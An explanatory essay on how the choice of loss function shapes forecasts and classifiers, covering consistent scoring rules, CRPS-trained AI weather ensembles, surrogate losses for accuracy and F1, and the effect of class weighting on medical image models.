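Organisations often ask for "a forecast" and choose an error measure later. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, uses a simulation to show how this can mislead. Four forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset on each of 100,000 days. The statistician knows how the simulation generates the values and always gives the true mean for the next day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. Mr. Bayes has the same knowledge as the statistician and also knows in advance which error measure will apply. In the table, percentage error is the miss divided by the outcome, and relative error is the miss divided by the forecast.

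| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (1 = 100%) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three forecasters, the statistician scores best only on squared error. The pessimist scores best on absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist scores best on relative error, though neither knows anything about the asset. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and here it is less than half the mean because a few very high values pull the mean up. Mr. Bayes forecasts the mean for squared error, 0.455 times the mean for absolute error, and 2.366 times the mean for relative error.

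To minimize percentage error, Mr. Bayes forecasts almost zero (0.0000000001). A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of the outcome, but there is no limit on how far a forecast that is too high can miss. A business that judges demand forecasts by percentage error may therefore reward its planners for forecasting too low. Gneiting cites three surveys, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents in business used percentage error.

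The remedy is to tell forecasters the loss in advance, or to ask for a particular summary and score it with a loss that is consistent for that summary. Gneiting calls a loss consistent for a summary if reporting that summary gives the lowest expected loss, whatever the true distribution. The loss is strictly consistent if every other answer gives a higher expected loss. A summary is elicitable if a strictly consistent loss exists for it, as one does for means and quantiles.

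Several losses can be consistent for the same summary. Squared error belongs to a family of losses consistent for the mean, and is the only member, apart from multiples of itself, that depends solely on the size of the error. A forecaster who knew the true distribution would make the same prediction under every strictly consistent loss in the family. But two consistent losses may rank imperfect forecasters differently, so a team still has to consider which errors matter most.

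A proper scoring rule is the equivalent of a consistent loss for forecasts of whole distributions. Gneiting proves that any consistent loss becomes a proper scoring rule if it scores a distribution by the summary that distribution implies. For instance, the bakery could score a probability forecast by the cost of the order it leads to. But every forecast with a 0.8 quantile of 120 loaves would then get the same score, even one that gives demand for 200 loaves zero probability. Log loss, by contrast, is strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities achieve the lowest average loss.

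### Choosing a loss from stated preferences

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology used to ask its staff to forecast tomorrow's maximum temperature without saying which summary it wanted. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes how a team there worked backwards from what it believed the public would prefer. The team thought people would prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. It also thought they would prefer a 9°C error and a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, since a 9°C error damages the bureau's reputation hardly more than an 8°C one.

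Absolute error gets the first preference wrong, with averages of 1 for the five small errors and 0.8 for the alternative. Squared error gets the second wrong, with 40.5 for the pair that people prefer and 40 for the other. The bureau chose Huber loss, which satisfies both preferences. It grows with the square of the error up to a chosen size, here 3°C, and linearly beyond that.

The best answer under Huber loss lies between the median and the mean. For the bakery, it would be about 103 with a changeover at 20 loaves. If the busiest day brought 300 customers instead of 200, the mean would rise from 110 to 120, but the Huber answer and the median would not change. That helps when a few records are wrong, but it is a drawback if the bakery loses money mainly on rare busy days.

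### Quantities with no loss of their own

Banks often want to know how much they would lose on average in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. This average is called the conditional value-at-risk, or expected shortfall. Gneiting proves that no loss function is strictly consistent for it.

*Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) gives a short proof that a loss function can teach a model to predict a statistic only if mixing two distributions with the same value of that statistic leaves the value unchanged. The average over the worst 10% of cases fails this condition. Suppose investment A always loses 10, while investment B loses 20 with a probability of 5% and otherwise loses nothing. The average over the worst 10% of cases is 10 for both. If a fair coin decides between them, the chance of losing 20 is 2.5% and the chance of losing 10 is 50%. The worst 10% of cases then consist of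 2.5 percentage points with a loss of 20 and 7.5 with a loss of 10, so their average is 12.5.

No loss function can make the right answer the best forecast for A, B and the coin toss. If 10 were the best forecast for both A and B, it would also be the best forecast for the coin toss, because the expected loss for the coin toss is the average of the expected losses for A and B. But the right answer for the coin toss is 12.5.

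A bank can get around this in several ways. It can replace the measure with an expectile. Ziegel shows that expectiles are the only measures that have a loss of their own and meet a standard set of requirements for measuring risk, one of which is that merging two portfolios never adds to the total risk. The bank can also predict several high quantiles, each with its own pinball loss, and average them, though Ziegel points out that this doesn't settle how to compare rival forecasts. It can forecast the quantile and the average beyond it together, since Tobias Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that a suitable loss exists for the pair. Or it can forecast the whole distribution under a proper scoring rule and calculate the figure from that.

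### Why squared error blurs the weather

An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather to predict temperature, wind and other quantities at every point of a global grid. The first successful models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, predicted a single value for each quantity at each point and were trained to minimize squared error, so they learned to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm could hit either of two towns, such a model predicts a weaker storm spread over both.

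In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) derive how much blurring squared error rewards. Let the real weather pattern have a variability of 1. If the forecast pattern has a variability of σ and a correlation of ρ with the real one, the average squared error is:

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

Mean squared error is lowest when σ, the forecast's variability relative to that of real weather, equals ρ, the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as real weather has an error of 0.80, while one with only 60% of that variability has an error of 0.64. Small features are usually the hardest to predict, so the model smooths them most, and the smoothing grows as it forecasts further ahead. Meteorologists use the term "double penalty" because a forecast that puts a storm slightly out of place is wrong both where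 the storm occurred and where the forecast put it, while a forecast with no storm is wrong only where the storm occurred.

Subich and colleagues continued GraphCast's training with a modified loss that treats too little variation and misplaced variation as separate errors. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the real energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km. The new version stayed realistic down to about 160 km, where it began to show too much fine detail rather than too little, so the two limits aren't strictly comparable. It also no longer made tropical cyclones too weak, and it placed them as accurately as before. The new version produces one sharp, plausible forecast but still doesn't give the user probabilities for the alternatives.

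### Scoring a whole distribution

Forecasters get probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts called members, each of which describes one way the weather might develop. To train a model that produces an ensemble, a team needs a loss for distributions of numbers. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bakery's model gives the true probabilities and demand turns out to be 120. The forecast F is 0.3 between 80 and 100 loaves, 0.6 between 100 and 120, and 0.9 between 120 and 200, so the score is:

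20 × 0.3² + 20 × 0.6² + 80 × (0.9 − 1)² = 1.8 + 7.2 + 0.8 = 9.8

CRPS is strictly proper. For a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error, so it can compare distributions and single numbers on one scale. Averaged over the bakery's four outcomes, the true distribution scores 16.2 and the best single number, 100, scores 22. CRPS also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles, so a model that minimises it learns every quantile at once.

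For an ensemble, CRPS is the average distance from the members to the outcome, minus half the average distance between members. Training typically uses very few members and a version of the score that corrects for the small ensemble size. With two members, the corrected score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member, or zero if the outcome falls between them. Spreading the members very widely doesn't help, because the model generates each one from independent random noise, and both would often land far from the outcome on the same side.

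However, if one of the two members matches the outcome exactly, the corrected score is the same wherever the other member is. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) fixed this in *AIFS-CRPS* by mixing in 5% of the ordinary score. They work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that also runs a leading physics-based ensemble. ECMWF's earlier AI model, trained on squared error, lost fine detail over a ten-day forecast, while the members of the CRPS-trained ensemble kept theirs. The new ensemble also beat the physics-based one by 5% to 20% on most upper-air measures.

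It did worse at the top of the atmosphere, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the low weight their loss gave to errors there. ECMWF has since put a model of this type into operation, and *Hybrid ensemble forecasting* (2026) describes that model's training objective as based on CRPS.

Google DeepMind's FGN, offered as WeatherNext 2, is also trained on CRPS. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) compared it with GenCast, the company's previous ensemble model, on 2023 weather. FGN had a better CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average, and its forecasts didn't blur.

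CRPS scores each location separately. As Alet and colleagues point out, a separate model for every location could therefore have an excellent CRPS everywhere and still produce impossible weather maps, with no link between neighbouring towns. A forecaster who needs the total rain over a river basin would get the wrong range of totals. FGN seems to avoid this because all the randomness in a forecast step comes from 32 numbers that affect the whole map, although faint honeycomb patterns appear in some of its forecasts. ECMWF changed the loss instead, and *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) reports that scoring several spatial scales separately gave more realistic small-scale variation without making the forecasts less accurate.

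### The dispute over record heat

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that the AI models they tested, which gave single forecasts, underestimate record-breaking heat, cold and wind compared with ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) that this compares two different kinds of forecast, because the AI models estimate an average while the physics forecast is one possible course of the weather. A single run can overshoot the average, which helps on days that turn out to be extreme.

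The bakery's forecast of 110, for example, is the exact mean, but it falls short by 30 loaves on average on days when demand is above 110, and by 90 on days when demand is 200. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about weather. Even a perfect forecast of the mean would fall further short for more severe events, so a growing shortfall doesn't prove that a model can't predict unprecedented weather.

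Wessel and colleagues therefore compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% better than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to 9% to 16%, but its proper scores for extremes were still worse than those of the AI models. GenCast is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a forecast in many small steps, and it doesn't train on CRPS, so the advantage seems to come from learning a distribution rather than from one particular loss.

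A model can score better on extremes overall and still forecast worse when records fall. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a version of CRPS that counts only the range beyond the old record. It covers every day, so it penalises false alarms as well as misses. On this score, WeatherNext 2 beat the physics ensemble by 20.8% for record heat two days ahead. About 99% of that gain came from cases where no record fell, and when heat records did fall, its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse than the physics ensemble's. But for the most extreme cold, all four AI ensembles in the study did better than the physics ensemble on the events themselves. Results for wind were mixed.

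The choice of reference data also affects these results. Nobody measures the temperature at every point of the globe, so researchers compare forecasts with reconstructions of past weather, which often disagree about where records were broken. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored two-day temperature forecasts against one reconstruction, the three AI models trained only on another had a CRPS 43% to 61% worse than the physics ensemble's. Wessel and colleagues also checked forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was still better than the physics ensemble at predicting whether a record would be broken, but its advantage on the Brier score was 10%, compared with 24% on the reconstruction used in their main analysis.

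## What if the success measure cannot be used as a training loss?

The bakery can train directly on its costs, because the cost changes a little with every loaf. Many teams judge their models by measures that don't change gradually. A clinic counts wrong diagnoses, a fraud department counts how many of its alerts were real, and a shop checks whether the right products came top of the list. A training procedure can't use these measures to work out which way to adjust the model's parameters. The team therefore trains on a surrogate loss, but improving it may not improve the real measure.

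### Why accuracy gives no direction

Many classifiers produce a score and label a case positive if the score is above zero. Let y be 1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one. The margin m is y times the score, so m is above zero when the classifier's label is right and below zero when the label is wrong. As with the spam filter earlier, a small training step seldom moves a margin across zero, so the number of errors usually stays the same.

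The F-measure (defined below) has the same problem because it is a ratio of such counts. Ranking scores depend only on the order of the items, so they don't change until two items swap places.

Methods that don't need a slope seldom help. As Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, finding the model with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for many kinds of model. Surrogate losses replace the step at zero with a curve or a slope:

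| Margin m | Error | Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) | Logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | Exponential loss, e⁻ᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 2.72 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

When a margin rises from −1 to −0.5, the case still counts as an error, but all three surrogates fall. The logistic loss is the log loss of the previous section, written in terms of a score instead of a probability. All three are also convex, so they have no separate dips. For a model linear in its parameters, small downhill steps therefore lead towards the lowest average loss from any starting point. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, but the surrogates still provide a slope that training can follow.

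### Four cases where log loss and accuracy disagree

A lower surrogate loss can come with more errors. Suppose two models estimate the probability that each of four cases is positive:

| Case | True class | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Positive | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Negative | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Negative | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 | | 100% | 75% |
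| Average log loss | | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.51 in every case, so its average log loss is −log 0.51 = 0.67. Model B has a loss of 0.01 in three cases and 0.92 in case 2, which averages 0.24. B has the lower log loss because it is nearly certain, and right, about three cases, but A has the higher accuracy because it gives the true class a probability just above 0.5 in all four.

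If the team can change the cut-off, B looks better. At 0.3, B labels all four cases correctly, while A labels them all positive and gets two wrong. So B's low log loss did reflect useful information, which was lost at a cut-off of 0.5.

### What consistency guarantees

Theorists ask whether such conflicts disappear as training gets closer to the best possible surrogate loss. Let R(f) be the error rate of a model f over the whole population, and let R* be the lowest error rate any rule could reach from the same information. R* is often above zero. For example, if 60% of patients with certain symptoms are ill, even the best rule is wrong about 40% of them. Let Rφ(f) be the model's average surrogate loss φ over the same population, and let Rφ* be the lowest average any rule could reach. The surrogate is consistent if the excess error R(f) − R* shrinks to zero whenever the excess surrogate loss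 Rφ(f) − Rφ* does.

Bartlett and colleagues prove a more exact statement, which holds for any population and any model:

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*

The function ψ depends only on the surrogate, and an example shows where it comes from. For patients who are ill with a probability of 0.6, a score of s gives an average exponential loss of 0.6e⁻ˢ + 0.4eˢ. The best score is about 0.2, where the loss is 0.98. The loss is 1 at a score of zero and higher at any negative score, which would label the patients healthy. Labelling them healthy therefore adds at least 0.02 to the loss and raises the error rate among them from 40% to 60%. So an excess exponential loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of about 0.20.

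Under hinge loss, the best score for the same patients is 1, which gives a loss of 0.8, and any score on the wrong side again gives a loss of at least 1. The wrong label therefore adds at least 0.2 to the loss and exactly 0.2 to the error rate, so a model with an excess hinge loss of 0.02 has an excess error of at most 0.02.

| Surrogate | ψ(θ) | Excess error allowed by an excess loss of 0.02 | Excess error allowed by an excess loss of 0.005 |
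|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Squared hinge | θ² | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With exponential loss, a team has to cut the excess loss to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error. The bound is for the worst case, and Bartlett and colleagues show that it is tighter when few examples have probabilities near one half.

A surrogate can also look reasonable but have no guarantee. A convex loss is consistent for accuracy only if it slopes downwards at a margin of zero and has no kink there. One of Bartlett and colleagues' examples is e⁻²ᵐ for margins m below zero and e⁻ᵐ above, which always decreases but has a kink at zero. Whenever the probability of the positive label is between one third and two thirds, the score that minimises the expected loss is zero, which favours neither label.

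The hinge loss has the better bound, but it has a kink of its own at a margin of 1, which slows down optimisation. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that the square-root pattern of the exponential loss is typical of smooth surrogates. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) presents a loss that has no kinks and a bound as good as the hinge loss's. It is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and curves smoothly outside that range. On a set of small photographs with deliberately corrupted labels, it beat cross-entropy by 2.6%.

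### When the choice of models is limited

The bound compares a model with the best rule of any kind, but in practice teams search a limited set, such as all linear models or all settings of one neural network. Suppose the four cases above are the whole population and training can produce only model A or model B. Minimising log loss then selects B, however much data the team has, even though B gets one case in four wrong and A gets none wrong. If training could produce any model, the two measures would not conflict, because a model that gave every true class a probability of 1 would be best on both.

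Zhong therefore argues that ordinary consistency is not relevant once the set of models is restricted. An H-consistency bound, where H stands for that set, compares a model with the best one in the set:

R(f) − R*(H) + M ≤ Γ(Rφ(f) − Rφ*(H) + Mφ)

R*(H) and Rφ*(H) are the lowest error rate and the lowest surrogate loss in the set, and Γ is a function that starts at zero and rises. M and Mφ are minimizability gaps. Each is the difference between the loss of the best single model and the loss a team could reach by choosing a model from the set separately for each case. In the example, B has the lowest log loss, 0.24. Using B for cases 1, 3 and 4 and A for case 2 would lower the loss to 0.18, so the gap is 0.06.

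For log loss, Γ(t) is √(2t), so a gap of 0.06 allows an excess error of up to about 0.35, even after training has reached the lowest log loss available. B's excess error is 0.25. The published theorems assume a richer set than two models, so this calculation only illustrates how the gap matters.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, point out that the gap is often close to zero for complex neural networks, because they can separate the classes almost perfectly. They also concede that their finite-sample guarantees weaken when a model is very large relative to its data. For some tasks, this kind of bound guarantees nothing useful. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies models that learn which of two answers people prefer. It proves that, for sets of models typical of unconstrained neural networks, a surrogate loss close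 to the minimum guarantees only that the ranking error is at most 1 above the best, which is always true because an error rate can't exceed 1.

### The F-measure and its cut-off

When a disease is rare, as in the earlier example, accuracy can favour a model that labels everyone healthy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test flags 20, of whom 8 are ill. The test has 8 true positives (TP), 12 false positives (FP) and 2 false negatives (FN).

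The F-measure ignores the healthy patients whom the test correctly left alone. It combines precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill (8 of 20), with recall, the share of ill patients whom the test flags (8 of 10). In its most common form:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The test scores 16/30, or 0.53, and declaring everyone healthy scores 0. A more general version, Fβ, weights recall more when β is above 1 and precision more when β is below 1.

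F1 isn't an average over cases, so how much an error lowers it depends on the results for the other cases. If the test had flagged only the 8 ill patients, one false alarm would have lowered F1 from 0.89 to 0.84. After 12 false alarms, one more lowers it only from 0.53 to 0.52.

The usual solution is to train a model with log loss to estimate probabilities, then try different cut-offs on separate validation data and keep the one with the highest F1. The formula for F1 shows why this works. F1 is twice the number of ill patients flagged, divided by the number of ill patients plus the number of patients flagged. Flagging one more patient, who is ill with probability p, adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The best rule is therefore to flag everyone whose probability is above half the highest F1 that any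 rule can reach. If the best possible F1 is 0.6, the cut-off should be 0.3. The team has to search for the cut-off because it doesn't know the best F1 in advance.

*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves the same point differently. For any given recall, a cut-off on the right score produces the fewest false alarms, so no other way of choosing whom to flag can give a higher F1.

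In *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2018) extend the guarantee to models whose probabilities are imperfect. If P is the share of positive cases, training with log loss and then choosing the best cut-off gives:

shortfall in F1 ≤ (1.41/P) × √(excess log loss)

When half of the cases are positive, an excess log loss of about 0.001 guarantees an F1 within 0.1 of the best. When 1% are positive, the same guarantee requires an excess below about 0.0000005. So the bound is weakest for rare classes, which are the main reason to use F1.

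The two-step method needs a surrogate that preserves probabilities, as proper scoring rules do. Hinge loss is a bad choice here because it doesn't preserve them, even though it is the surrogate with the best bound for accuracy. The score that minimizes expected hinge loss is 1 for any case with a probability above one half and −1 for any case below it, so a patient with a probability of 0.6 gets the same score as a patient with a probability of 0.95.

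Kotłowski and Dembczyński first tested this on artificial data with 25 kinds of case, each with a random probability of being positive, and no limit on the form of the model. With logistic loss, the gap from the best possible F1 vanished as the data grew, but with hinge loss it did not. When they used only linear models, hinge loss came close to the best F1. A linear model can't reproduce the jump from −1 to 1 that would minimize hinge loss, so its scores still ranked the cases roughly by probability.

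On two real datasets, the choice of loss made very little difference to F1. The researchers suspect that no linear model could match the true probabilities there, in which case the theorem would offer little guidance. In a test on images that could have several labels, one cut-off shared by all labels beat a separate cut-off for each, even on a measure for which separate cut-offs are better in theory. They attribute this to a single cut-off being less prone to overfitting, so a shared cut-off may suit a team with little validation data.

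### Training on the F-measure more directly

A team can instead train on a smooth approximation of F1. *sigmoidF1* (2021) replaces each yes-or-no prediction with a number between 0 and 1 from an S-shaped curve. A positive case with a value of 0.8 then counts as 0.8 of a true positive and 0.2 of a false negative. The loss is 1 minus the F1 calculated from these soft counts. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) similarly smooths a ranking score, which would otherwise jump when two items swap places.

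Such imitations can rank models in the wrong order or give training too little signal, as models A and B show. At a cut-off of 0.5, A has an F1 of 1 and B has 0.67. With their probabilities as the soft counts, A scores only 0.51 and B scores 0.82, so B ranks higher, as it did under log loss. A curve that is much steeper around 0.5 can correct the order, giving about 0.95 for A and 0.67 for B. But that curve is almost perfectly flat at 0.40, where B makes its one mistake, so training would get almost no signal to fix it.

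*sigmoidF1* reports that its loss gave better F1 scores than several other losses on six datasets. It used a fixed cut-off of 0.05 because 0.5 gave scores of zero on the small datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how well log loss would have done with a tuned cut-off. The paper calls ordinary log loss a good default.

Mao and colleagues object to tuning the cut-off for a different reason. For a linear model, changing the cut-off shifts the dividing line between the classes but can't turn it, and the best line for an F-measure may point in another direction. Their method, METRO, starts from a guess λ for the best F1 and looks for a model that makes this quantity positive:

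2TP − λ(2TP + FP + FN)

If such a model exists, an F1 above λ is possible and the guess should go up; otherwise it should come down. For a fixed λ, the quantity is a sum over cases with a fixed penalty for each kind of error, so a weighted surrogate loss can replace it. In their experiments, Mao and colleagues instead tried a range of values for λ and kept the best. The table gives the average F1 over five runs of a small neural network distinguishing two classes from each of three image collections.

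| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, standard cut-off | 0.900 | 0.927 | 0.968 |
| Logistic loss, tuned cut-off | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Weighted logistic loss, tuned cut-off | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| METRO | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.971 |

METRO has the highest average each time, but on CIFAR-100 its lead over the next method is smaller than the variation between runs. Mao and colleagues say they still need to test it on more imbalanced data, where the choice of measure matters most. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning* (2026) extends the theory to examples with several labels each. For now, log loss with a tuned cut-off seems the sensible starting point, because it takes one ordinary training run and the team can reuse the probabilities if it later changes the measure.

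These methods need a formula for the measure. *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates* (Jiang, Adigun and colleagues, 2020) deals with measures that a team can calculate for a finished model but can't write as a formula. Its method uses a few chosen surrogates, such as the average loss on positive cases and the average loss on negative ones. It makes several small changes to the model, records how the measure and the surrogates change, and uses this to estimate which surrogate to reduce next. The method did about as well as methods that use the formula, and brought substantial gains when there was no formula. It can work well only if the surrogates together capture most of what drives the measure.

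### When one score improves and another does not

One surrogate can be consistent for several measures at once. According to *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026), cross-entropy is consistent for accuracy, for having the right answer among the top k, and for a ranking score called DCG. This guarantee applies only to the result of perfect training. Real training stops earlier, when some measures may be close to their best values and others far from them.

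In *Beyond Surrogates*, Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) study how bad one measure can be when another is nearly perfect. They find that perfect accuracy guarantees nothing about ranking. If two films have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of pleasing a user, a model can rank them in the wrong order without losing accuracy, as long as it scores both above 0.5.

Ranking measures also differ from one another. AUC is the share of pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant item that the model puts in the right order. NDCG, a version of DCG scaled so that a perfect list scores 1, gives much more weight to the top of the list. Suppose a shop has one product that a customer wants and 1,000 that the customer doesn't. If the model ranks the wanted product second, only one pair in 1,000 is in the wrong order, so AUC is 0.999, but NDCG is only 0.63. In this example, an NDCG of at least 0.63 guarantees an AUC of at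 least 0.999, because the wanted product must be first or second.

Pu and colleagues prove a general version of this asymmetry. When few items are relevant, a small shortfall in AUC can come with a shortfall in NDCG larger by a factor roughly proportional to the number of items. A small shortfall in NDCG can also come with a larger one in AUC, but that factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of items.

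They also trained recommenders with three losses on MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings. Log loss scores each film separately, BPR compares films in pairs, and ListNet compares whole lists.

| Loss | AUC | NDCG, top 10 | Share of relevant films in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.9047 | 0.2140 | 0.1574 |
| BPR | **0.9212** | 0.2349 | 0.1871 |
| ListNet | 0.9207 | **0.2434** | **0.1935** |

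A team that chose by AUC would pick BPR for its lead of 0.0005 and get a worse top ten. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so the difference in AUC may be noise, but even if the two losses tied on AUC, the team would miss ListNet's advantage in NDCG. Pu and colleagues' simulation is weaker evidence because they built in the kind of ranking error they expected from each loss. If a shop's customers look only at the first ten products, the team should compare its candidate losses on a measure of those ten.

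## Should the costs of wrong decisions go into the training loss?

The bakery could train a model on its own costs and get the cheapest order directly. The same approach is possible wherever some errors are worse than others. A hospital that worries more about missed pneumonia than about false alarms could give missed cases more weight during training. Or it could train a model to estimate the probability of pneumonia as accurately as possible, and consider how much worse a missed case is only when deciding whom to treat. With unlimited data and no limit on the form of the model, both methods lead to the same decisions. Real projects have limited data and restricted models, and experiments so far have given conflicting results about which method works better.

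### The cut-off that the costs imply

Suppose a missed case of pneumonia costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a patient has pneumonia with probability p, treating them costs 1 × (1 − p) on average, because the treatment is a false alarm with probability 1 − p. Not treating them costs 99 × p. Treatment is cheaper when:

1 − p < 99p, so 1 < 100p, so p > 0.01

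The hospital should therefore treat everyone whose probability of pneumonia is above 1%. In general:

cut-off = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case of pneumonia costs 99, treating 1,000 patients who each have a 2% chance of pneumonia costs about 980, because about 980 of them don't have it. Treating none of them costs about 1,980, because about 20 cases are missed. If each patient's chance were 0.5%, treating everyone would cost about 995 and treating no one would cost about 495.

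If better follow-up care reduces the cost of a miss from 99 to 19, the cut-off rises to 0.05, and the hospital can keep the same model. With more than two possible actions, a single cut-off isn't enough, but the hospital can still use the probabilities to calculate each action's average cost and choose the action with the lowest.

This method relies on accurate probabilities near the cut-off. If a model gives a 0.5% probability of illness to a group of patients of whom 2% are ill, the hospital will leave them untreated, at twice the cost of treating them. The error of 1.5 percentage points changes the decision here, though it would rarely matter at a cut-off of 0.5.

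### What class weights do to a model's predictions

The usual way to put such costs into training is class weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that depends on its true class. With a weight of 99 for pneumonia and 1 for everything else, a patient with a true probability of q who gets a prediction of s has an average log loss of:

−99q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

The slope of this loss is zero when:

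s = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

If the true probability is 0.05, the weighted loss is lowest when the model predicts 4.95/(4.95 + 0.95), or about 0.84. The weighting therefore causes even a well-trained model to overestimate the risk.

| True probability | Best prediction with a weight of 99 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |

Weighting turns a true probability of 0.01 into 0.50, so the standard cut-off of 0.5 on the weighted predictions selects the same patients as a cut-off of 0.01 on the true probabilities. A team that used both the weights and the 0.01 cut-off would count the costs twice and treat patients with a true risk as low as about 1 in 10,000.

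Balancing the training data has the same effect. Suppose 1% of patients are ill. If a team discards healthy cases until half of the sample is ill, an ill patient counts 99 times as much relative to a healthy one as before. The team can convert the predictions back to true probabilities by reversing the formula. But the conversion changes only the model's outputs, and the weighting may also have affected what the model learned.

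### An experiment on X-rays and photographs

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether weighting helps or harms learning. They trained a 121-layer neural network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with one disease or "no finding". In four versions, they gave one disease 99 times the weight of every other class. In a fifth, they weighted every class by its rarity. They also trained a different kind of network on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the extra weight on the hardest class in each (cats and maple trees).

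They compared weighted training, which uses the weights in the loss, with training the same network on ordinary log loss and then applying the weights to its predictions. With several classes, applying the weights means multiplying each probability by its class's weight, then dividing by the sum of the weighted probabilities. For example, if a network gives an X-ray probabilities of 0.90 for no finding, 0.08 for infiltration and 0.02 for pneumonia, a weight of 99 on pneumonia and 1 on the other classes changes these to about 0.30, 0.03 and 0.67.

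Autor and colleagues scored both procedures on the weighted loss, which is the objective in weighted training. They also scored the final classifications on utility, which is the total weight of the correctly classified cases divided by the number of all cases. The table gives averages over five runs. Lower loss and higher utility are better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
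|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | **0.749** | 0.292 | **0.309** |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | **0.383** | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | **0.211** | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | **0.347** | 0.355 | **0.363** |
| All diseases, by rarity | 0.723 | **0.696** | 0.125 | **0.130** |
| Cat | 0.033 | **0.024** | 0.988 | **0.989** |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | **0.159** | 0.960 | **0.969** |

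Adjusting after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in all seven cases. In six of them, the worst run with later adjustment beat the best run with weighted training. The exception was infiltration, the most common of the four diseases, which also had the smallest gap. Even weighting each class by its rarity, a standard remedy for unbalanced data, did worse than training without weights and adjusting afterwards.

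The effect on decisions was much smaller. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia, 2% for pneumothorax and only 0.1% for cats, and didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. Smaller gains are expected because many changes in a predicted probability don't move a case into another class. The pneumonia result also depends on few patients. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training images, and if it was equally rare in the test images, the test set had only about 55 cases.

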